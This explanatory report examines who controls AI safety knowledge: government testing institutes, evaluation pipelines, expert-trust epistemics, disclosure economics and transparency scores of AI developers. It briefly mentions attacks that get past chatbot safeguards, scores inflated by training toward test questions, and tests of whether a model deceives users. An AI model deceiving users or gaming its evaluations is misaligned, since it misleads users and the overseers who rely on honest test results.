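# Who controls AI safety knowledge and evaluation results

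## Who holds what is known about AI safety

Knowledge about AI safety covers the harm that advanced AI systems can do and how well safeguards against it work. The most closely held knowledge concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models and can test them before anyone else. A few government institutes also run tests, as do outside evaluators, which are organisations that a developer invites to test a model or review its safety work. Everyone else, including legislators and the public, depends on what these groups share.

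The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that drew on more than 100 experts, describes an information asymmetry, in which one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the others lack. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems they found during development and how the model performed on internal tests. They keep much of this information private. Outsiders cannot close the gap by building a comparable model, since one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), by a working group that advised California's governor, identifies similar gaps in information about data acquisition, safety and security practices,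 testing before release and the effects of models once they are in use.

### The testing institutes and their names

The UK government set up the first state body for testing frontier models, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), in November 2023, the month of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced a US AI Safety Institute the same month and placed it in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The two signed an agreement to work together in April 2024, and the UK announced a partnership with the Canadian institute that May, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). By November 2024, ten such bodies belonged to an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which NIST now calls the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

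The names of the two oldest members have changed as well. On 14 February 2025 the British body became the AI Security Institute, keeping the same initials. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By 12 October 2026, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Older documents on the US AI Safety Institute or CAISI therefore concern the same office.

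Both institutes rely on developers' consent. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of a British ministry, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

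### Five kinds of knowledge

An organization can have a lot of one kind of safety knowledge and almost none of another. The table shows what each type of organization usually holds in late 2026, though specific laws and contracts change this in some cases.

| Kind of knowledge | Developer | Government tester | Invited evaluator | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Its own, and often what others found on its models | Its own | Its own, on agreed terms | What the law makes developers file | What the others publish |
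| Test methods and question sets | Its own | Its own, partly secret | Its own | Little | Some software, tests and guidance |
| Access to models | Full, including unreleased models | By agreement, sometimes before release | By invitation | Little | Released products; open-weight models in full |
| Records of use and incidents | Its own services | What developers share | Little | Incidents that developers must report | Scattered cases |
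| Know-how about safeguards | Most of it | Some, from trying to break them | Some | Little | Published research |

An evaluation result is the outcome of a test of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Whoever runs the test has the result first. Developers publish some of their results in a system card, which reports the tests and safeguards for a released model. Government testers also withhold some results. The AI Security Institute had evaluated 16 models by its first anniversary and wrote that it could not release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies, so some American results are presumably unavailable to most officials.

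The public tends to get the general procedure for a test but not the questions. In 2024 AISI put over 600 private chemistry and biology questions to several models, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). The same year it released Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests, for free, and it later released dozens of the tests themselves. CAISSI has taken a similar approach to guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for public comment on a draft about measuring uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than without it.

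A description of a method can leave out the detail that matters. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) gives an example from criminal courts. A DNA-matching program called FST overstated the likelihood of guilt because it excluded certain weakly informative parts of the genome. Nobody could have learned this from its documentation. Experts discovered it by auditing the source code, which they had only because a judge had ordered its disclosure in an earlier case.

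Access means being able to run the model oneself, and it ranges from a chat window to a version with the safeguards off to the model's own files. Developers have all of these, even for models they use only internally. Outsiders get only the access to closed models that the developer grants, but anyone can download the files of open-weight models. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, match the performance on cyber tasks of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. An academic with enough computing power can therefore study roughly what closed models could do half a year ago, but can't learn about the closed models' safeguards this way.

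Since mid-2026 the US government has also influenced who gets access to AI models. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that in September the White House asked both firms to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. The administration had reportedly dropped the request by 11 October (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

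Records of use and incidents are the most scattered kind of safety knowledge. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) distinguishes "upstream" information about how a developer built a model from "downstream" information, such as operating logs, complaints and incident records, which is split between deployers and users. If a hospital runs a chatbot on a developer's model, the hospital receives the complaints and the developer may never learn of them. Official collection of these records is at an early stage. A White House task force announced on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents with their models. Three weeks later, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed the sharing of incident information among areas for future work.

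Know-how about safeguards covers how to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, how to filter and monitor its use, and how attackers get around these defenses. Developers have most of it because they build the safeguards. Specialists at the AI Security Institute try to break the safeguards and help strengthen them under voluntary arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI, described in the institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Much of this knowledge is skill that can't be transferred by publishing documents. Cen and colleagues find seven things unequally distributed in lawsuits over AI, including expertise, computing power and infrastructure. Even if a court orders a company to hand over its logs, the other side still needs people and machines to make sense of them.

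### From the test to the newspaper

In this invented example, a company plans to release a new model in six weeks, and a government institute wants to know whether the model could help an untrained person produce a dangerous pathogen. The procedure follows the pilot scheme in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, and the numbers mark the points where someone decides what gets passed on.

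AISI can't start testing until the company grants access. The company decides whether AISI sees the model before release, which version it sees and for how long. On the first day, the testers put a large set of private questions to the model. A second AI model, which the testers have already calibrated against human graders, grades the answers using a marking scheme written by subject experts. The tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a written report. AISI warns against making strong claims based on this stage alone.

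If the scores look much like those of earlier models, the testers may stop. If the scores are worrying, the testers decide (2) how much deeper to go. The next round takes another week or two, as staff work by hand to draw out abilities that the quick test missed and experts do some probing of their own. If that result is also bad, the institute can bring in a full team of experts and run a trial in which novices attempt harmless stand-in tasks, some with the model and some with ordinary tools such as internet search. That takes several more weeks, so the whole sequence may well take longer than the six weeks before release. The decision about how deep to go is the easiest one to overlook, because it determines what evidence will exist. If the quick test wrongly clears a model, there is no stronger finding to withhold, because nobody ran the tests that would have produced it. AISI lists the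 rate of such misses among its open questions.

If the trial goes ahead and the novices do clearly better with the model, the institute decides (3) what to tell the company and what to tell ministers. The company needs the exact prompts that got past its safeguards, while a minister needs a page or two. The company then decides (4) what to print in the system card and (5) what to tell any other authority. Its safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, may leave it a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that Google DeepMind's framework does. Google DeepMind says it will "aim to share" information with governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk, but it decides what to share, and it does not commit to publishing its evaluation reports on models it deploys.

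The institute decides (6) whether to publish anything under its own name, how soon and in how much detail. AISI's practice has varied widely. In May 2024 it published headline results within weeks of running the tests, which were on models that were already public, but it did not name the models and referred only to "several LLMs" (large language models). Its first public analysis of trends across its testing came out on 18 December 2025, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), and drew on two years of results. The most restrictive case is CAISI, which stopped publishing in 2026.

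Last, a journalist decides (7) which part of this to report. The citizen may read that the model "passed government safety tests", although no tester concluded that. The AI Security Institute states that its tests are not safety certificates and that it never endorses the safety of a model. The company makes three of the seven decisions, the institute three and the journalist one. The citizen cannot tell from the article what the company and the institute decided.

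### Being believed and holding the evidence

The reader of that article has to trust someone else's account. A body has epistemic authority on a matter when people who cannot check its statements accept them anyway. Control of information is the power to decide who sees the evidence. The two often go together, but either can exist without the other. The UK government claims both when it presents its summary of AISI's private testing as a "clear, authoritative picture" of what frontier systems can do.

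American courts have trusted forensic software without requiring its developer to disclose the source code. TrueAllele is a commercial program that analyses DNA evidence, and defendants have repeatedly asked to inspect its code. Cen and colleagues traced 24 proceedings with disputes over access and found that judges declined to order disclosure in 21. In one of them, a 2015 California case, the court held that expert testimony and peer-reviewed studies were enough to assess the program, although most of that evidence came from the developer, who had a financial interest in the program. In 2021, a New Jersey court considered the same kind of evidence, noted that the developer had written six of the seven studies himself, and granted access.

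A company that declares its own model safe has better evidence than anyone, but it also has an obvious motive, so a sceptic can reasonably discount what it reports. In explaining why outside testing helps, AISI says an evaluator's legitimacy comes from independence and the absence of conflicts of interest, neither of which good access supplies. An evaluator can also lose legitimacy without any change in who holds the information. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, and that critics fear the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry. Others expect the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. If the critics' suspicion spreads, people will doubt even the findings that nobody has altered.

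Control of information has limits. Cen and colleagues argue that one form of access can often substitute for another. Someone who is not allowed to see a model's internals can sometimes learn about as much from enough queries, user logs and computing power. But outsiders need permission for some of those substitutes too, and this leads to a problem the same paper calls the "privatization of proof". The holder of the evidence asks the outsider to show why access is necessary, but the outsider would need the evidence to do so.

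## Why it matters who holds the evidence, and why some of it is withheld

People who cannot examine the evidence for a claim can still have good reason to believe it. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that a layperson's belief is rational if the layperson has good grounds for thinking that an expert has done the necessary inquiry, even if the layperson could not repeat the inquiry or understand the result. Someone who insisted on checking everything personally would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, because nobody has the time or training to check everything. Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 99-author physics paper on charmed particles. No author could have done the experiment alone, and many would not have known how a given number in the paper was obtained.

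A chain of trust has to end with somebody who holds the evidence. Hardwig also says a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, lies, or covers for colleagues. He worries less about these faults when experts deal with each other, because other specialists can test a biased colleague's arguments and will discover the bias. A layperson who trusts physics therefore relies partly on rival physicists. One participant in the experiment expected another group to get considerably better results within three years.

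Keeping test results private removes this check. A university biologist has the training to judge whether a model's answers about pathogens are dangerous, but if the developer doesn't share the answers, she can't judge them any better than a layperson can.

### Judging experts without seeing their evidence

Hardwig thought that a layperson's grounds for trusting an expert are not evidence for the claim itself. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* argues against this "no-evidence thesis". Either way the layperson needs some grounds, and Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds that a novice can use when two experts disagree:

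- the arguments that each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- assessments of the experts by third parties, including degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Suppose a developer announces that its new model gives novices no real help in making a pathogen. An outside biologist doubts the claim, but the developer has not published the test behind it.

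Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, which only specialists can assess, from exoteric ones, which anyone can. Most of an expert's premises are esoteric, so a novice can rarely follow the full argument but can still watch the debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, that is some sign of greater expertise, though Goldman warns that a polished speaker can give the same impression. Secrecy makes this sign misleading. The developer can cite a test that the biologist has never seen, and she can't reply, so the developer seems to win the argument because it has better access to the evidence, not because it has greater expertise.

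A doctorate and a good publication record show that someone can run an AI safety test, but they don't show what a particular test found or whether an employer let the tester write it up.

When evidence is withheld, outsiders can still learn almost everything about a developer's interests and biases, because anyone can find out who owns a company and what it stands to gain from a release. This information can be very useful. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knew nothing about oncology could have trusted a favourable report less after seeing who sponsored it. Knowing an AI developer's interests can likewise lower a reader's confidence in its claims, but it doesn't provide another estimate of the risk.

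Track records may be a novice's best evidence about experts, in Goldman's view, because a claim that only experts can assess when it is made may later become one that anyone can check. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can check by looking up. When an AI developer says its chatbot refuses dangerous requests, outsiders start trying to disprove the claim on the day of release. They have to wait until an open-weight model catches up to check claims about what a closed model can do, and they may never be able to check claims about a model used only inside the company. Track records are least useful for rare disasters. If the true chance of one is 5% a year, an expert who wrongly puts it at zero still has about a 60% chance of looking right for a decade. Experts also build track records only from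 predictions recorded publicly in advance, which excludes most confidential assessments.

How much weight expert agreement deserves depends on where the experts got their information. If they have all read the same announcement and nothing else, their agreement adds very little evidence.

Goldman is cautious about how much any of this helps a novice, even when the evidence is public. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that novices have good reason not to try to settle the issue themselves, but doubts that the alternatives reliably give them better-justified judgments. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is much more hopeful. She argued in 2011 that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can assess scientific testimony by considering the experts' expertise, honesty and "epistemic responsibility", and whether trustworthy experts agree. She applied these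 criteria to global warming and found the assessment easy.

Climate science is close to the best case for Anderson's method, because its researchers publish in journals, work in many countries and depend on many funders. Her signs of irresponsible conduct include avoiding peer review, refusing to share data without good reason, and telling the press about a finding before telling colleagues. A developer shows all of these signs when it announces its safety results on launch day, in its own document, and withholds the data. But a developer has an excellent reason not to publish its test questions about pathogens, and an outsider cannot tell this refusal from one meant to protect a launch date.

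Anderson advises suspending judgment on disputed questions until experts reach a consensus. Bommasani and colleagues note that experts disagree about how probable the most severe risks of frontier AI are. But a legislature considering a bill can't suspend judgment for long, since not acting on the bill is also a decision.

### What outsiders can infer from silence

Economists reached a more optimistic conclusion about secrecy in the early 1980s. Under certain conditions, a seller discloses everything because staying silent would only hurt it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a monopolist selling closed boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box has room for up to 100 apples, and the seller cannot lie about the number inside. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, buyers conclude that there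 are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller expects this and so prints the true number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gets the same result from a "persuasion game", in which a salesman may conceal any of his data about a product but may not misreport them. The buyer does best to assume that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

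The same reasoning works for AI safety. In a simple example, every model has a safety score between 0 and 1, where 1 is safest and all scores are equally likely. Each developer knows its own model's score, can publish it or stay silent, and wants outsiders to think its model is safe. At first, outsiders assume that a silent developer's model is average, at 0.5. Every developer with a score above 0.5 then publishes. Those still silent average 0.25, so developers between 0.25 and 0.5 now do better by publishing. The average of the rest falls to 0.125, and so on down to zero. Economists call this unravelling, and if it worked in practice, disclosure laws would be unnecessary.

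Milgrom states that his result requires the buyer to be able to verify statements like "I have reported everything I know." Hardly anyone outside a frontier developer can do this. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance that an audit of a developer could provide, and judge the top two not yet feasible. Only the highest level would allow an auditor to rule out significant deception by the developer.

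*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explains why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting what the firm earns. Investors can't tell whether a manager has any information, so a firm with bad news can pass for one with no news. Similarly, a developer with a bad test result can pass for one that never ran the test.

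How much can it hide? Let p be the probability that a developer has a result. (Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, which sets out the general version of the model, uses p for the opposite probability.) Suppose that developers publish results of t or higher and withhold anything lower. An outsider looking at a silent developer has two possibilities to weigh:

- The developer has no result. This has probability 1 − p, and the model's expected safety is the overall average, 1/2.
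- The developer has a result below t. This has probability p × t, and the expected safety is t/2, halfway between 0 and t.

The outsider's estimate for a silent developer is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

[(1 − p) × 1/2 + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A developer whose result is exactly t must do equally well by publishing and by staying silent. Otherwise some developers near the threshold would switch, and the threshold would move. Publishing gets it an estimate of t, so the expression above must also equal t. Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

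t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

The table shows the threshold for several values of p, along with two other quantities that follow from it.

| Chance that a developer has a result (p) | Developers withhold results below (t) | Share of all developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
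| 1 | 0 | 0% | none |

When p is 1, everyone knows that every developer has a result, and the model gives full disclosure again, as in Grossman and Milgrom. But even if nine developers in ten have run the test, developers still withhold the worst 24% of results, which are the ones the public most needs. At p = 0.5, outsiders rate every silent developer at 0.41. Those hiding a result average about 0.21, so silence makes them look twice as safe as they are. Silent developers with no result average 0.5, so they look less safe than they are, and they can't prove that they aren't hiding anything.

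The formula rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that developers can't publish false results, that publishing has no direct downside for them, and that they care only about what outsiders think of them now. It also assumes that outsiders know p and draw the correct inference, and that whether a developer has a result is unrelated to how safe its model is.

Some of these assumptions make the problem look smaller than it is. A developer that suspects trouble may choose not to run the test, which makes silence a worse sign than the formula implies. Readers may also not notice what is missing. If they treat every silent developer as average, developers can withhold everything below 0.5. Publication costs can also lead to withholding, as in an older model covered in Smith's notes, where everyone knows the firm has the information but publishing it costs an amount c. With uniform scores, the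 firm withholds everything below 2c, so a cost of 0.1 hides the bottom fifth of results.

In other ways the formula is too pessimistic. Smith points out that managers often disclose bad news, perhaps to build a reputation for openness or because they fear lawsuits. A frontier developer expects to release another model within months and has similar reasons to be open.

Grossman's argument also covers only facts that are easy to state and check, like the weight of a diamond. His contrasting example is a doctor whose contribution to the study of ulcers might take four years of medical school to explain. Most safety results are more like the doctor's research. When buyers can't check quality, Grossman argues that a warranty can replace disclosure, because a seller who won't promise full compensation for a breakdown must expect breakdowns. Warranties work less well for the gravest AI risks, because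 the damage could exceed what the company can pay.

A real developer also runs many tests. Milgrom considers a buyer who can only take in a few of the salesman's many pieces of data. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. This selective disclosure happens even though the buyer is perfectly rational. Milgrom's buyer knows how many pieces of data there are, but a reader who sees ten good results usually doesn't know whether the developer ran ten tests or fifty. If scores are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, the best ten of fifty will average about 0.89, even though all fifty average about 0.5.

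Outsiders would therefore benefit from knowing which tests a developer has run, even without seeing the results. In Dye's later model, presented in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information. A public list of tests could similarly lead developers to disclose some of the results without any duty to publish them. This is part of the reasoning behind clinical trial registries and proposals for similar registries of AI evaluations. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the AI industry has not yet settled on shared norms for transparency. Without agreement on which tests developers should run, a developer can easily explain away its silence about any one of them.

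### When many people rely on one source

Public debate also guards against error because many people take part in it. The jury theorem, which comes from the 18th-century French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, shows how strong this effect can be. If 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out.

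If all 101 voters take their answer from one source that is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time, and the other 100 voters add nothing. Partial dependence also does serious damage. If only 21 follow the source and the other 80 judge for themselves, the majority's accuracy drops to about 71%. Once 51 follow it, the source decides every vote, regardless of how the other 50 vote.

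Goldman makes the same point about experts using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. The weight of an expert's opinion is the probability that the expert would hold it if it were true, divided by the probability that the expert would hold it if it were false. For an expert who is right 60% of the time, this ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Starting from even odds, one such opinion raises the probability of the claim to 60%, and a second, independent one raises it to 69%. But if the second expert is as likely to follow the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right, the probability stays at 60%. Goldman calls such an expert a "non-discriminating reflector". Even an expert who follows the first only 40% of the time adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the first is right or wrong.

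A claim about a frontier model can easily seem better supported than it is. For example, a newspaper reports a figure from the developer's system card, a think tank cites the newspaper, and a legislator's briefing cites the think tank. All four documents rely on the developer's test, so if the test was faulty, all four are wrong, even though they look like separate sources.

Experts can be useful without starting from scratch. Goldman gives credit to someone who hears the first expert's reasons, looks for objections that the first expert missed, and would have disagreed if they had found a good one. Publishing the full data from a test lets outsiders do this and makes their reasoning more independent, although a mistake in the test itself could still mislead everyone who uses the data. A second organization that runs its own test protects better against such mistakes, but less so if it borrows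 the developer's questions or tests a version of the model that the developer picked.

Independent judgment becomes valuable when people have evidence to base it on, so none of this is a reason to prefer a crowd to an insider. If 101 independent outsiders have so little evidence that each is right just 51% of the time, their majority is right only about 58% of the time. An honest developer with good data could easily do better.

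### The reasons for secrecy

Even strong advocates of outside scrutiny don't want everything published. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential. The five most common reasons for withholding information each apply to only some kinds of knowledge.

**Misuse.** In a 2011 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a risk that comes from spreading true information an "information hazard". The obvious kind is a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea can also be hazardous without the details, if it leads someone to work on something dangerous. An attention hazard arises when the information is already public and pointing it out causes harm.

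Publication can help defenders as well as attackers. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in 2020 that which side benefits more depends on whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, and whether there is a fix that can be spread easily. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more, because the vendor can issue a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming the same for AI research, since some of the weaknesses it exposes are in society and have no patch.

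By this standard, a prompt that gets past a hosted chatbot's safeguards should be withheld until the developer fixes the problem, which it can do for all users at once. If the model is open-weight, the developer can't recall the copies, so the prompt stays dangerous. Instructions for making a pathogen are worse, because the defence may be a vaccine that takes months or years to develop. The misuse argument therefore justifies withholding harmful model outputs, the most sensitive test questions, working attacks on safeguards and sometimes access to the model itself. It doesn't justify withholding the fact that a test took place, how many people took part, or results on other subjects, such as whether a model deceives its users.

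Headline results are the hardest to decide whether to publish, because attackers would learn from an announcement that a model greatly helps novices make weapons which model to get. This is a serious concern if anyone can already download the model, but a much weaker one before release, when the developer can still hold it back. Withholding only the alarming results wouldn't keep them secret, though. If an institute published every reassuring result and said nothing about the others, attackers could infer a bad result from its silence, just as Grossman's buyers infer poor quality from a missing label. To keep the alarming results secret, the institute would also have to withhold some reassuring ones, and everyone else would lose that information.

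A test loses its value if the model has seen the questions. Questions posted online can end up in training data, and a developer may also train towards them on purpose. Scores then rise without any change in what the model can do. This is a good reason to keep questions and marking schemes private until the testers retire them, but not to hide the scores or the general method. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the test, so a private AI test could hide a flaw like the one in the DNA program FST. Testers can reduce this risk by showing the questions to a few outside specialists in confidence.

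One reason to withhold evidence is to protect trade secrets. Rivals would like to know how a developer selects its training data or builds its filters, and a company that had to reveal this would have less reason to invest in it. This argument applies to much of the know-how about safeguards and to some kinds of access. Customer privacy is also a reason to withhold individual conversations in usage records, but not a count of incidents.

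Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a firm's cash flows. This definition helps predict what firms will withhold, but it is too broad to justify secrecy, because it also covers a failed safety test that drives away customers. To justify secrecy, the loss has to come from competitors copying something, not from buyers finding out the truth. A score on a safety test rarely gives a competitor much to copy.

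Even real trade secrets don't have to stay inside the company. Brundage and colleagues point out that firms routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential acquirers and testing laboratories under controlled terms. They propose that an AI auditor could give its full report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version.

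National security is one reason to withhold evidence. Some tests draw on what governments know about weapons, and the questions alone could show an adversary which steps specialists consider difficult. Results on a foreign model could also reveal what an intelligence service knows about it. This reason applies to questions and detailed results on nuclear, chemical, biological and advanced cyber weapons. It doesn't apply to tests of whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice or encourages self-harm, and it rarely applies to the general procedure for a test.

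Outsiders have particular trouble challenging a claim that a result is too sensitive to publish, because the evidence for that claim is usually the result itself. A legislator with security clearance can ask to see it, but a journalist can't. Governments also have their own interest in secrecy, since an agency that learns a model is very good at finding software flaws may want to use those flaws before anyone fixes them.

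People speak more candidly when they expect their words to stay private. An engineer may describe a near miss to a colleague but not to the public, and a company may show testers an early model only because they will keep its faults confidential. The American and British institutes both depend on developers' consent for access to models, so either could lose access to a company's next model by embarrassing it over the current one. The need for candour is a reason to protect interviews, drafts and early warnings. It is a much weaker reason to withhold finished results, and weaker still where the law gives testers access that a developer can't take away.

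The disclosure model gives this argument some support. Suppose a law makes developers publish every result but lets them decide whether to test, and outsiders treat an untested model as average. A developer then gains nothing from testing, because its expected score is 0.5, the same as outsiders would have assumed, and the test costs money. If developers may withhold bad results, testing raises the estimate they can expect. At p = 0.5, a developer with no result gets an estimate of 0.41, while one that runs the test gets 0.59 on average, because it publishes a good result and hides a poor one. Real developers have other reasons to test, including their own need to know whether the product works. Still, a duty to publish could lead some of them to test less, unless the law also specifies which tests they must run.

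## What developers publish about their own models

AI developers publish much less than the simplest economic model of disclosure predicts. In that model, developers publish everything because outsiders assume the worst about any who stay silent. Researchers have measured the shortfall by scoring the companies' public documents and counting their research papers.

### Scores for disclosure

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build other products on. They asked 100 yes-or-no questions about whether each company had made particular facts about its flagship model public, such as how much energy was used to train it or which outside groups tested it for risks. Two team members scored every answer separately and agreed on 89% of them. The scores are for flagship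 models as of May 2025, such as Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since replaced.

The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM came first with 95, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

Companies were most open about their rules for customers, and all 13 say which uses they permit and prohibit. They were most secretive about training data. They averaged 15% on five questions about the data's size, its languages and subject matter, and whether outsiders could examine or recreate it. Eight companies scored zero. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists training data among the things developers keep private.

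Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence that their safeguards work.

Outsiders have trouble checking even the published results. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from questions that were in the training data.

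Wan and colleagues explain that companies publish more about capabilities than about risks because high capability scores help sell a model, whereas reporting a risk may lead to more lawsuits from customers harmed by it. In the disclosure models, a cost like this leads firms to withhold poor results even when everyone knows they have them.

Customers can also push companies to publish more. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risk when they build it into their own products and may want evidence about it first. This fits Grossman's argument about the boxes of apples, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored only 39.

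The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The recent fall is weak evidence by itself that companies have become less open, because the team made the questions stricter, keeping only nine of the 100 unchanged and writing 55 new ones. The drop in cooperation is better evidence. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies the team contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report on their practices, compared with 30% in 2025. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had disclosed before. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

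Several companies declined to take part, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. Wan and colleagues list some of the reasons they heard, without naming the companies that gave them. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said it was too busy. A third thought this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that focus on business customers, although the three highest scorers all have that focus.

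The team sent all 13 companies their draft scores and gave them a week to respond. Companies corrected or clarified about 19 answers each on average, which raised the average score by almost 10 points, from about 31. A low score therefore partly reflects how little effort a company put into answering.

Public information can also be hard to find. For six companies that did not submit reports, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched public documents and had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. For each company, the agent found information the researchers had missed on an average of 13 questions and missed information they had found on an average of eight. A journalist or a legislator's assistant will probably overlook more than these specialists did.

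### Promises in safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scores the commitments in 12 companies' frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which were adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere had the lowest score, 8%. The researchers describe their standard as aspirational, but a company that copied the best commitment on each criterion from its competitors would score 54%.

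One criterion covers the sharing of evaluation results. 85% of the marks depend on whether the company commits to sharing results with the public, governments and its own board. The other 15% depend on whether it promises to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference or suppression, and all 12 companies scored zero on this part.

Anthropic scored highest on this criterion, at 77%. It commits to publishing summaries, informing its board and notifying a government authority if a model needs more than a set baseline of protection. OpenAI and Microsoft scored 64%. OpenAI promises to publish the results behind its decisions on "major deployments", but it doesn't commit to alerting anyone outside the company if a model reaches its most dangerous capability level. Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Cohere scored 43%. Amazon, Meta, xAI and the Emirati company G42 scored 21%, and Magic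 and Naver scored zero.

These differences barely affect the overall ratings, because the criterion makes up only 1.25% of the total (a tenth of one half of one quarter). SaferAI also gives some marks for transparency under governance, but a company could still score quite well overall while promising to publish very little.

SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether the scoring was too generous.

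Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks during the study and made some commitments vaguer. Google DeepMind replaced three named internal councils that had a role in safety decisions with an "appropriate governance function". It had also given doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of a speedup that would cross a threshold, but the new version refers only to "historical rates". xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, and now says that it "may" do so.

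A company can have good reasons for such changes. It may have learned that a threshold was badly chosen, or it may have kept a practice and only stopped describing it. Neither company published a clear justification, so outsiders can't tell whether this was the case. Anthropic handled a larger change better in February 2026. It published a long explanation when it removed its commitment to pause development even if competitors did not. SaferAI's scores are for the version before that change.

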